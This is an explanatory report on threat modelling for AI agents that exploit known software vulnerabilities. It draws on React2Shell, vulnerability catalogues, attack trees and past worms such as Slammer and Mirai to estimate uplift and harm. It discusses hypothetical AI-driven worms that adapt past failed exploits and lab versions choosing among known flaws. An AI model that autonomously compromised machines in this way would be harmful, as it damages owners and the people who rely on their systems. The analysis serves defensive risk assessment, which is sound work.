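# Threat modelling for autonomous AI agents that exploit known vulnerabilities at scale

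## What known vulnerabilities and threat models are

A known vulnerability is a software flaw that someone has publicly disclosed, usually with a patch available. Security researchers also call it an n-day or one-day vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or cause damage. Once a flaw is public, anyone with an exploit can attack machines that haven't been patched, and for serious flaws somebody usually posts an exploit online. Most break-ins rely on weaknesses that were already public, such as unpatched flaws, services left open to the internet and weak passwords, so the attackers don't need to discover anything new.

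Threat modelling means working out who might attack, what they can do, by which routes, and what harm would follow. Attackers were using fixed scripts to exploit known vulnerabilities automatically long before language models existed, so those scripts are the natural baseline for judging newer methods such as AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools and chooses its next action from what it observes. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra harm that AI lets attackers do. It is easy to forget that estimating uplift requires estimating the harm attackers could do without AI as well as with it.

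### One flaw, from discovery to the machines that stay unpatched

React is a widely used library for building websites. In late 2025, a flaw in one part of it, Server Components, was found to let a stranger with no account run commands on the web server. According to the timeline in React (2025), Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November through Meta's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such reports, and Meta's researchers confirmed it the next day. A fix existed by 1 December, and the React team spent two days testing it with hosting companies and other affected projects. On 3 December the team released the patch and disclosed the flaw, with a severity score of 10.0, the highest on the industry's common scale. The flaw soon became known as React2Shell.

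It also had a number, CVE-2025-55182. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw one identifier, so that people discussing a flaw can be sure they mean the same one. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*, a numbering authority assigns the identifier and adds a description and references, and the programme then publishes the record. Many numbering authorities are software makers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the authority whose remit best fits the product gets the first chance to assign a number. If it declines, or does not respond within 72 hours when the flaw is already public, a higher body decides. Authorities are also to assign numbers whether or not a fix exists, so a CVE number does not show that a patch is available.

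The patch window is the time between the disclosure of a flaw and when the owner of a given machine patches it. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) puts the first working public exploit at about 30 hours after disclosure. Many supposed exploits had circulated before then, but Davidson warned that they were not genuine and that anyone who tested a server with one could wrongly conclude it was safe. Some attackers began before a working exploit was public. Amazon observed attempts by two groups with Chinese state backing within hours of the announcement, according to CyberScoop's *Attacks pinned to critical React2Shell defect surge, surpass 50 confirmed victims*. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* also describes scanning and attempted attacks within hours.

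Mass exploitation, the use of the same weakness against many machines chosen because they are exposed rather than for who owns them, began slightly later. For *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) monitored 511 internet addresses that had no real machines behind them. Their equipment answered incoming connections and recorded what arrived. They found no React2Shell attacks before 5 December, Indian time, which is roughly when the working exploit appeared. By the end of the month, 735 different source addresses had sent attacks, and one source in the Netherlands had tried all 511 addresses. Nobody has a reason to single out an empty address, so this traffic is a fairly pure sample of mass exploitation. For the same reason, the telescope would miss almost all activity by an attacker who picks targets with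 care, so it cannot settle what happened in the first hours.

Several attackers can break into the same unpatched server within days. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, reconstructs one such case. On the afternoon of 5 December, someone installed software that used the server to mine cryptocurrency. Over the next two days, apparently unconnected attackers added back doors and more miners. On 7 December, someone replaced the website with a warning in four languages to patch immediately. The organisation learned of the break-in only because a user reported that message. Its logs held suspicious requests from more than 100 IP addresses.

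A week after the patch, CyberScoop reported that more than 165,000 internet addresses had vulnerable code, and that the security company Wiz estimated half of the exposed systems were still unpatched. The US cybersecurity agency CISA brought its deadline for federal agencies forward from 26 December to 12 December. Even so, attackers were still exploiting the flaw a year later. In December 2026, *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) reported that one campaign had used it to steal more than 50,000 credentials (passwords and access keys) from over 400 organisations.

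Some owners do not know that they run the affected software. Next.js, a popular framework, includes its own copy of React, and Davidson notes that many tools for spotting outdated components therefore miss it. Other machines run software that its maker no longer fixes. Shadowserver's *Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans* (2026) counted more than 511,000 Microsoft web servers that were online in March 2026 after their normal support had ended. More than 227,000 of them were also past the extended period in which Microsoft still supplies security updates, so a new flaw in those servers may never be patched.

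### Zero-days, weak passwords and misconfiguration

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw its vendor does not yet know of or has not yet patched. The owner of an affected machine can do little about it except switch the service off. A flaw can go from zero-day to known vulnerability in an afternoon. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes a flaw in PHP, a language that many websites run on, that attackers were trying to exploit from 17 October 2026, four days before the patches. It reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* agrees that the flaw was exploited but disputes the mass activity. Whichever is right about volume, a patch gives attackers information about the flaw, since anyone can compare the repaired code with the old.

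Weak passwords have no CVE number and no patch, because the software is working as its maker intended when it lets in someone who guessed correctly. Under the CVE rules, a misconfiguration should count as a vulnerability if it is an insecure default setting, but not if it is a well-documented change that an authorised user makes. A database that ships open to the whole internet can therefore have a CVE number, while one that an administrator opens has no entry in the catalogue, even though the result for an attacker is the same. Any estimate that starts from CVE numbers will miss part of what low-skilled attackers use.

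### Scripted tools, worms, botnets and agents

A scripted tool is attack software whose author fixes its actions in advance. Such tools can compromise many machines quickly without being sophisticated. In April 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, described an operation against servers with the React2Shell flaw that compromised 766 machines within 24 hours. Once the operators had found a vulnerable server, they could steal credentials without further manual work. Baines (2025), in *React2Shell and What Our Canaries See*, examined attacks on decoy servers in the first days after disclosure and found the techniques simple and easy to detect. The attackers varied how they probed for the flaw, but then almost always sent the same instruction to download and run a program.

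A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. A botnet is a group of compromised machines controlled together. An attacker may well use a worm to build a botnet. Both can exist with or without AI.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an AI agent as a system that takes in information from its environment, keeps track of its state over many turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions towards a goal, and changes its environment through tools. An agent differs most clearly from a script when an attempt fails. Suppose a tool tries a published exploit on a web server and gets an error message. A script records the failure and moves on to the next address, or runs whatever fallback its author wrote for that error. An agent may infer from the wording that the server runs a different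 version, look up what is publicly known about that version, and change its approach. It may also misread the message and spend an hour on a machine that was never vulnerable.

A script can have hundreds of branches, but it can adapt only to situations a person foresaw, while an agent can also adapt to ones nobody did. This suggests that agents should matter most in attacks that fail for reasons that vary from one machine to the next. An agent has little to adapt to when the same request works on every vulnerable server, as it did on many servers in December 2025.

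Incident reports often don't distinguish between attackers who use AI tools and AI agents that act autonomously. CloudSEK's *React2Keys*, the first-hand account of the campaign that Arghire reported a year later, calls the campaign "AI-powered". The phrase could equally describe a criminal who asked a chatbot to tidy up a script or an agent that chose its own steps on each machine, and only the agent would be a new kind of attacker.

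### What a threat model contains

A threat model specifies an attacker, the attacker's capability, a route, an asset and a harm. In one entry for React2Shell, the attacker might be a small-time criminal who can run a published exploit but could not write one. The route is an unpatched web server, the asset is the server's computing power and the keys stored on it, and the harm is the cost of the stolen computing and the clean-up. Changing any one element creates a different threat. An intelligence service, for example, may want to break into the same server for entirely different reasons. Analysts can fill in these elements using several established methods, which serve different purposes.

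Attack trees deal with routes and their cost. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. Some branches are alternatives (OR), and some are steps that the attacker must all complete (AND). Costs on the outermost branches then carry up to the root by two rules:

- cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest branch
- cost of an AND node = the sum of the costs of its branches

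Schneier's example is a safe. The cheapest way in without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person better, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of the whole attack rises only to $60,000, because threatening that person is now cheaper than bribing them. Blocking one route therefore raises the cost of an attack only to that of the next cheapest route. The tree can also be used to find the best attack for someone with little skill. Its cost and skill values are the natural place to represent AI, because an agent can change the result without adding a branch, by lowering the cost of branches that used to require an expert.

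STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, is a checklist for people who design software. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). For each part of a system, the analyst considers which of the six could happen there. React2Shell is a case of elevation of privilege, which makes most of the other five possible. STRIDE is good at keeping analysts from overlooking threats. However, it doesn't describe attackers or estimate how likely each threat is, so designers can't use it on its own to decide whether to worry more about a teenager or a government.

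*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, describes an intrusion as a kill chain of seven successive phases: reconnaissance, weaponisation (joining an exploit to a program for remote control), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. An intruder must complete every phase, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops that attempt. Patching blocks the exploitation phase by removing the flaw. Mass exploitation shortens the chain because trying every address takes little reconnaissance. When a phase is blocked, a scripted tool moves on to another target, whereas an agent might try to find a way past the block.

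MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, gives analysts a shared vocabulary for describing attacks. It lists techniques that attackers have used in real intrusions and groups them by purpose, such as gaining initial access or moving to other machines on the same network. An attack through React2Shell, for example, falls under the technique "Exploit Public-Facing Application". Analysts can use these labels to compare a scripted campaign with an AI-run one step by step. The catalogue does not record how often a technique succeeds or how much damage it causes.

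### A first estimate of harm

For mass exploitation, the simplest estimate of harm is a product:

harm = exposed machines × share compromised × harm per machine

Exposed machines are those that still have the flaw and that an attacker can reach over the internet. The figures below are invented round numbers.

| Attacker | Exposed machines | Share compromised | Harm per machine | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
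| Scripted tool | 100,000 | 2% | $500 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent that recovers from some failed attempts | 100,000 | 3% | $500 | $1,500,000 |
| Agent that also does more damage on each machine | 100,000 | 3% | $800 | $2,400,000 |

The uplift in the last row is $1.4 million, which is the $2.4 million total minus the $1 million of harm from the scripted tool. An agent might compromise a larger share of machines, because it can work around obstacles that stop a script. It might also do more harm per machine, because it can read what it finds there and act on it. It cannot put the vulnerable software on more machines or stop owners from patching. If owners patch half of the exposed machines before the attack, the total in the last row falls to $1.2 million, close to the scripted tool's total.

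The number of exposed machines shrinks as owners patch, so an attacker who gets a working exploit sooner can reach more of them, and AI may well help with that. An attacker who can exploit ten flaws instead of one can also reach the machines exposed by each flaw. In both cases, the agent reaches more of the machines that owners have already left exposed.

The share of vulnerable machines that are compromised is also capped at 100%. If a script already gets into 80% of the machines that have a flaw, an agent that gets into all of them can increase the harm through this factor by at most a quarter. This kind of uplift is therefore more limited for flaws that are already easy to exploit.

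Reliable figures for the formula are hard to obtain. CyberScoop's report gives 165,000 vulnerable addresses for React2Shell but also 644,000 domains, so an estimate that counts domains starts almost four times as high. Davidson pointed out that some hosting companies had shielded their customers in ways that scanners could not detect, so some apparently vulnerable servers were safe. For the December 2026 campaign, Arghire counts over 400 victim organisations, while CloudSEK counts more than 19,000 victims. Harm per machine is also hard to estimate when several attackers share a server, as in the Japanese case. A newcomer who installs one more miner adds less harm than the average, and a sum over campaigns counts the same clean-up several times. Numerical risk models address some of these problems by replacing each single number with a probability distribution.

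### Why low-skilled attackers and states need separate models

Schneier thinks any discussion of security has to answer the question "Secure from whom?", among others. An analyst at the security company Rapid7 told CyberScoop that attacks using the React2Shell vulnerability ranged from "low-skill opportunistic abuse", such as botnet software and coin miners, to attacks by state groups. Defenders therefore can't tell much from the flaw alone about who is using it or what they want.

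Here, a low-skilled attacker is one who can run tools but not write them. "Limited" is a broader term that also covers attackers short of money, time or access, including an automated attacker that runs on a modest AI model. Such an attacker has no preference among machines and tries another when one is patched. The product above fits this behaviour because the total depends on how many machines are exposed and very little on which ones.

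A model of mass exploitation fits state attackers badly. Hutchins and colleagues wrote their paper because the defences that had reduced the risk from worms and viruses were failing against well-resourced groups that pursue chosen targets for years. Those groups work by hand inside the network and can turn to zero-days when a patch closes the easier route. The risk they pose is better measured as the chance that repeated attempts compromise one particular organisation, multiplied by a loss that may be enormous, than as an average harm per machine. Patching may end a low-skilled attacker's interest in a machine, but it removes only one of a state's several options. A hardened target, which is patched, monitored and restricted well enough to resist routine attacks, may barely matter in a model of mass exploitation but be the whole subject of a model of espionage.

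Cost estimates in an attack tree also depend on the attacker's skill. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage from a handbook on securing servers, points out that estimates which assume an attacker has to hire help do not hold for a skilled attacker, and that hours of work may be a better unit in that case. It recommends modelling as many types of attacker as seem realistic. The uplift an agent provides depends on skill too. An intelligence service already employs people who can adapt an exploit when it fails, so an agent mostly saves them time. Someone who could not adapt the exploit themselves gains that ability, even if the agent is mediocre by a professional's standards.

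## Scripted worms and botnets, 2001 to 2017, and estimates of their harm

Five outbreaks between 2001 and 2017 (Code Red, Slammer, Mirai, WannaCry and NotPetya) give the best evidence of how much harm scripted code can do by itself. Four of them spread through flaws that Microsoft had already patched, while Mirai at first spread through default passwords.

### Code Red and the epidemic equation

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye disclosed a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software, and a patch was available by 26 June. A worm that used the flaw appeared on 12 July but hardly spread. Its author had mistakenly made every copy work through the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly attacked machines that earlier copies had already tried. A nearly identical version without the mistake began to spread on 19 July. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) counted more than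 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak.

The number of active infections rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening. Dedicated web servers stay on all night, so Moore and his co-authors suspected that many victims were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the outbreak with an equation that epidemiologists had long used for diseases:

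da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

- *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already compromised, from 0 to 1.
- *t* is time in hours, so da/dt is the speed at which that share grows.
- *K* is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine can find and compromise per hour at the start, when almost all the others are still uninfected.
- *1 − a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has not yet reached.

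The reasoning behind it is short. If there are N vulnerable machines, then Na of them are infected. Each one compromises K new machines an hour at first, but only K(1 − a) later on, because more and more of its attempts hit machines that already have the worm. Multiplying the two gives the number of new infections per hour, and dividing by N gives the equation. Its solution is an S-shaped curve:

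a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

In this equation, e is the constant 2.718… and T is the time when half the vulnerable machines are infected. The number of infected machines grows exponentially well before T, doubling every (ln 2)/K hours, or about 0.69/K, and levels off well after T as the worm runs out of targets. The model assumes that K is the same for every infected machine, that the worm chooses addresses at random, and that nobody patches or cleans a machine during the outbreak.

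Staniford and his co-authors found that K = 1.8 fitted the traffic of 19 July reasonably well. When the worm resumed spreading on 1 August, the best fit was 0.7. The code had not changed, so they attributed the difference to patching, which left fewer vulnerable machines for a random probe to hit. The ratio of the two values implies that a little under 40% of the original machines were still vulnerable. However, Moore's team saw about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, 77% of the July count. The equation seems to describe the shape of an outbreak better than the number of infected machines.

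Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC at the end of 19 July because its author had programmed it to switch to attacking the White House website. Restarting a computer removed the worm but not the flaw, so many machines were reinfected, some while their owners were installing the patch. Moore and colleagues also checked daily samples of machines that had been infected and found that the patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after the second outbreak had begun.

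The usual figure for the cost of Code Red and its successors is $2.6 billion, from the consultancy Computer Economics. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, which reported the estimate, about $1.1 billion of this was spent on cleaning infected systems and inspecting more than 8 million servers to see whether they needed the patch. The remaining $1.5 billion was lost productivity. Owners therefore inspected more than twenty servers for each machine infected on 19 July, and organisations that never had the worm must have borne a good part of the cost. CAIDA's *Code-Red Worms*, from the internet research centre where Moore worked, also describes routers and printers that the worm could not infect but that crashed or restarted when an infected machine tried to send them a copy.

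### Slammer's ten minutes

Slammer, also called Sapphire, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had patched in July 2002. The worm appeared six months later, shortly before 05:30 universal time on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, of which there were at least 75,000.

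If one infected machine becomes two after 8.5 seconds, the number after t seconds is 2^(t/8.5):

| Time since the first infection | Infected machines, if doubling continued |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 17,800 |
| 2 minutes 18 seconds | 75,000 |
| 3 minutes | 2.4 million |

The last row is impossible because it is more than thirty times the number of vulnerable machines that anyone counted, so the factor (1 − a) cannot be ignored here. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds corresponds to K = 0.69/8.5 = 0.082 per second, or 4.9 per minute. With that value and 75,000 vulnerable machines, the full equation gives 50% infected after 2 minutes 18 seconds and 90% after about 2 minutes 45 seconds.

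Moore's team gives K as 7 per minute, which does not quite fit. Dividing 60 seconds by 8.5 gives about 7, but that treats each machine as taking 8.5 seconds to find one victim, with the victims doing nothing in the meantime. In the equation, new victims start attacking at once, so K = 7 would mean a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. The choice makes little difference to the conclusion, because with either value the worm should have infected 90% of its targets in under three minutes.

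Slammer's spread followed the predicted curve at first and then fell below it, because the equation treats K as a constant and Slammer's K fell as the worm congested the networks it was using to spread. Unlike Code Red, Slammer did not wait for an answer from each address it tried, so its speed was limited only by the infected machine's network connection. Its copies were soon competing for the same bandwidth, and some networks shut down under the load. An infected machine sent about 4,000 probes a second on average in the early phase, so 75,000 machines at that rate would have sent 300 million a second. The measured peak, after about three minutes, was 55 million a second.

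Slammer carried no destructive code, so all its harm came from the congestion it caused. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a journal article by the same six researchers, lists cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and the loss of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. The London firm mi2g put lost productivity in the first five days at between $950 million and $1.2 billion, according to OODA Loop's *Counting the Cost of Slammer*. Such estimates are imprecise, as those for Code Red show. mi2g estimated that worm's lost productivity at $2.6 billion, while Computer Economics had reached the same figure for lost productivity and clean-up combined.

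Nobody has identified Slammer's author. The six researchers judged the author's programming skill to be "decent, but not remarkable". Much of the code came from an exploit that someone else had published, and the author's additions included three mistakes in the part that generated random addresses. The unremarkable programming and the mistakes had little effect on the outcome.

Many network operators began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections, because the worm had by then reached nearly every machine it could infect. An AI agent would have improved very little on Slammer's spread, and would have been far slower if it had reasoned about each machine.

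### Mirai and the default passwords

The best evidence on what unsophisticated methods can achieve comes from Mirai, a worm that began building a botnet out of security cameras, video recorders and home routers in August 2016. At first it spread by trying to log in to each device with a few usernames and passwords from a built-in list of 62 pairs, most of them factory settings that the owners had never changed. Because it didn't exploit a software flaw at that stage, its spread didn't depend on owners failing to install a patch.

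*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs the botnet's growth from seven months of data, including traffic to 4.7 million monitored addresses. Mirai infected about 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The number of infected devices then settled between 200,000 and 300,000 during September, rose briefly to 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

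Mirai spread slowly by the standards of earlier worms. The number of infections initially doubled about every 75 minutes, but then growth slowed. At the initial rate, 11,000 infections would have passed 64,500 in a little over three hours. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the devices' poor connections, the low success rate of password guessing, or a bottleneck in the servers that installed the malware may have slowed it. Most of the infected devices probed for new victims at under 250 bytes a second, while a machine infected with Slammer sent about 6,000 times as much.

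Mirai's operators used these feeble devices to cause serious disruption through distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it becomes unreachable. On 21 September 2016 they hit the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers computer crime, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. Attackers had targeted the site 269 times in the previous four years, and this attack was 35 times the average size of those. On 21 October another attack disrupted Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and users had trouble reaching Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Between late September 2016 and the end of February 2017, the researchers recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets.

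Multiplying the number of infected machines by the harm per machine gives a poor estimate of the harm from botnets that attack websites. The owner of an infected camera may have noticed nothing, and the people harmed often owned no infected device. The harm also wasn't proportional to the number of devices. A website that can easily handle a tenth of an attack may go offline under the full attack, so the last 50,000 devices can do more harm than the first 50,000. A model of this harm has to include both the size of the botnet and the capacity of its likely targets.

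"Low-skilled" can mislead as a description of Mirai's creators, three Americans aged 20 and 21 who pleaded guilty in a US court in December 2017. They had little money and no state backing, but they were quite capable programmers. Antonakakis and colleagues call the techniques "novice", and guessing factory passwords certainly is, but the three wrote working software that searched for devices much more efficiently than its predecessor, BASHLITE.

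After Mirai's source code appeared on a public forum on 30 September 2016, people could run the malware without being able to write it. The researchers identified 33 separate groups of control servers, with no infrastructure in common. Some operators added passwords or new ways of hiding, while others left the code mostly unchanged. Developing the software further didn't reliably produce a larger botnet. One group that kept changing its software ranked only 19th of the 33 by the researchers' rough measure of size. The largest group by that measure also attacked Dyn, in what seems to have been one of the most disruptive attacks of the decade. It showed no sign of having developed its software, so its operator seems to have run other people's code almost unchanged. The operator was probably targeting the PlayStation network and other gaming services, which would make the disruption to Amazon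 and Netflix a side effect.

Free source code had already given unskilled attackers much of what people now expect them to get from AI, which complicates estimates of uplift. An agent might get into some devices on which every password on the list had failed, but each would add only a little traffic, and running a language model against it could easily cost more than the device was worth to the attacker.

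Mirai's decline had several causes. Restarting a device removed the infection, although the device could be reinfected if its password stayed the same. The brief peak in November came from a variant that exploited a flaw in home routers, and it subsided after the German operator Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers. Elsewhere the fall was concentrated in a few networks. Telefónica Colombia had the most infected devices of any network in September, but the number had fallen by 98.5% by February. This suggests that some operators acted when their customers did not. Most of those customers probably did not know there was a problem.

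### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two outbreaks of 2017 used an exploit that came from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March, a month before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. After that, worm writers could use an exploit that most of them could not have developed themselves.

WannaCry, which used an exploit written by others, appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries, and the UK's National Audit Office found that at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England were disrupted. Estimates of the worldwide cost run from $4 billion to $8 billion. Before doing anything else, WannaCry checked whether a certain web address existed, and it shut down if it did. Marcus Hutchins, a young British security researcher, noticed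 the address in the code that afternoon and registered it, and new infections largely stopped doing damage. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. The US and British governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. The attackers first broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program common in Ukraine, and sent the malware out as a software update. Inside a victim's network, it spread through the same leaked exploit and by reusing passwords it found on infected machines, so one unpatched computer could infect patched ones. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to get their files back. A White House assessment, which former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to *Wired* in 2018, put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

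NotPetya spread quickly through the networks it had entered. Unlike WannaCry, it was not built to search the whole internet for victims, so it had mostly finished within a day without anyone switching it off. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers and reported a loss of $250–300 million.

The size of NotPetya's damage is poor evidence of what low-skilled attackers can do. Its spread inside each network relied on weaknesses that were already public, but the attackers first got in through a careful operation against one chosen supplier. WannaCry is more relevant here because the attackers needed only the published exploit and unpatched machines.

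### The worst-case worm

In *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004), Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, two of the researchers behind the epidemic model, tried to estimate how much damage a single worm could do to the United States. *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (Bekker, 2004) reports that they imagined a hostile state that wanted to cause as much economic damage as possible and had experienced programmers, months for testing, and zero-day exploits for services that nearly every Windows computer ran.

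Weaver and Paxson's estimate is a product of the same form as the first estimate of harm. They assumed 50 million infected computers and added up the lost working time, repair time, lost data and damaged equipment for each. With cautious values, the total was about $50 billion, or $1,000 per computer. Somewhat higher values gave more than $100 billion. They supported the figure of 50 million by pointing to Blaster, a 2003 worm. Microsoft had patched the flaw Blaster used almost a month before the worm spread, yet 8 million infected computers contacted Microsoft for the removal tool.

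They left out damage to critical infrastructure and all knock-on losses, which they thought other people often "grossly inflated". Stuart Staniford, originally the third author, withdrew his name because he thought the total was too low. Donelan (2004), in *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, complained that it was too high. He pointed out that some people already wiped and reinstalled their Windows computers a few times a year, and doubted that a worm forcing them to do it once more would add much to their costs. This is a fair point about home computers, but much less so about a port that cannot unload ships while its computers are down.

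The US Council of Economic Advisers later estimated that all malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, so the worst-case worm would have done about as much damage as a year of such activity.

Past outbreaks make it possible to test both factors in the product. The last column below divides the cost of each outbreak by the number of machines.

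| Outbreak | Machines infected | Age of the patch | Estimated cost | Cost per infected machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 | at least 23 days | $2.6 billion | $7,200 |
| Slammer, 2003 | 75,000 | 6 months | $0.95–1.2 billion | $13,000–16,000 |
| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 at peak | no patch (default passwords) | no reliable total | unknown |
| WannaCry, 2017 | over 200,000 | 59 days | $4–8 billion | up to $20,000–40,000 |
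| NotPetya, 2017 | 49,000 at Maersk alone | 105 days | over $10 billion | $5,000–6,000 at Maersk |
| Worst-case worm (2004 estimate) | 50 million | no patch (zero-days) | $50 billion or more | $1,000 |

No attack has come close to the worst case that Weaver and Paxson estimated in 2004. NotPetya, the costliest so far, did about a fifth of the $50 billion in damage they estimated, and less than that after inflation, since $50 billion in 2004 was worth about $65 billion in 2017. NotPetya's total also covers the whole world, while their estimate was for the United States.

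The estimate's two factors, 50 million machines and $1,000 per machine, look less sound. The outbreaks in the table infected far fewer machines, but each infected machine cost several times more. Part of the gap in cost comes from what people counted. The figure for Code Red includes inspections of healthy servers, and the figures for 2017 include lost business that Weaver and Paxson might have classed as a knock-on effect. But some of the gap must be real, because a company that loses nearly all its computers at once stops working, and that costs more than the same number of separate repairs. A population of 50 million machines would also include a great many home computers, which would lower the average cost because their owners would lose only a weekend's time.

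The test also has limits in the other direction. Hutchins cut WannaCry short on its first day, and the same code would have cost more if nobody had found the kill switch. Neither of the 2017 worms used a zero-day to spread, whereas the worst case depends on zero-days. Blaster is probably a better guide to how many machines a worm could infect through known vulnerabilities. At Weaver and Paxson's $1,000 per machine, its 8 million infections would come to $8 billion, close to the estimates for WannaCry and NotPetya, though that agreement may be partly coincidence.

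### Why a fixed set of exploits limits a worm

A scripted worm can infect only machines that have one of the weaknesses its author prepared for. In the epidemic equation, the number of these machines, N, is fixed on the day of release, and the infected fraction, a, can never exceed 1. Slammer reached this limit within minutes. Patching lowers the limit and also slows the worm, because K, the initial infection rate, falls in proportion to the number of vulnerable machines that a random probe might hit.

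Worm authors can raise the number of machines a worm is able to infect by including more exploits. Nimda, a worm of September 2001, had at least five ways of spreading and stayed active for months. But somebody has to write and test each exploit in advance, and each becomes less useful as owners deal with the weakness it targets. The Mirai botnet, for example, reached 600,000 devices only after a person had added the router flaw. It shrank again once Deutsche Telekom had fixed its routers, and the copies already in circulation could not look for another flaw to exploit.

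A worm that could choose from all known vulnerabilities by itself would not have this limit, and researchers built laboratory versions driven by AI models in May and June 2026. Such a worm would probably be slower, however. K depends on both the number of attempts per hour and the number of vulnerable machines, so a worm that could infect ten times as many machines but made a thousand times fewer attempts would have a K a hundred times smaller. Starting from Slammer's K of 4.9 per minute, that would lengthen the doubling time from 8.5 seconds to about 14 minutes, which is still faster than Code Red. Network operators began filtering Slammer within an hour, which was much too late, but the same response would have had a chance of stopping the slower worm.

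## Which known vulnerabilities attackers use, and what attacks cost them

A worm that could choose from all known vulnerabilities would have more than 250,000 options. Human attackers have had the same choice for years and have ignored nearly all of them, it seems mostly because another exploit would have cost more than it earned. AI could make exploits cheaper, so a threat model needs to cover both which vulnerabilities attackers use and why they ignore most of them.

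### The catalogue of exploited flaws

Since 2021 CISA has kept the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA's directive *BOD 22-01* created the catalogue and required federal agencies to fix the flaws listed in it. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for adding a flaw. It must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and owners must have a clear remedy, such as an update. Failed attempts and attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines, count as exploitation, but scanning for the flaw and publishing exploit code don't.

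CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue had 1,814 entries on 5 December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, which tracks CISA's data. When the catalogue reached 1,000 entries, CISA put the number of known vulnerabilities at a quarter of a million, so the catalogue contained 0.4% of them. Dividing 1,814 by that older total gives 0.7%, but the current share must be lower because the total has grown.

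Attackers have probably used a larger share of flaws than KEV lists, because an attack that nobody notices leaves no evidence for CISA to assess. CISA also designed the catalogue around risks to federal agencies, so a flaw in salon booking software may never get an entry, however often attackers use it. KEV also does not record the number of attacks. React2Shell, which attackers tried against the whole internet, has one entry, as would a flaw that a spy agency used once against one ministry. An analyst who uses KEV to model mass exploitation will therefore include some flaws that were used only in targeted attacks and miss an unknown number of widely exploited ones.

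### Severity scores and probability scores

React2Shell scored 10.0 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how severe a flaw is from 0 to 10. An analyst records how hard the flaw is to exploit (for example, whether it works over the internet and whether the attacker needs an account) and how badly it affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. A formula then turns these answers into a score. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets any stranger take full control of a program over the internet typically scores 9.8, or 8.8 if the attacker first needs an ordinary user account. The score does not depend on how many machines run the program.

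The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that anyone, anywhere, will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model trained on records of past attacks recalculates the score every day from facts such as the flaw's age and whether exploit code is public. If the scores are accurate, attackers will try to exploit about 20 of every 1,000 flaws with a score of 2% within 30 days. Because the score covers attempts anywhere, the chance that an attacker will try the flaw on one particular server may be much smaller.

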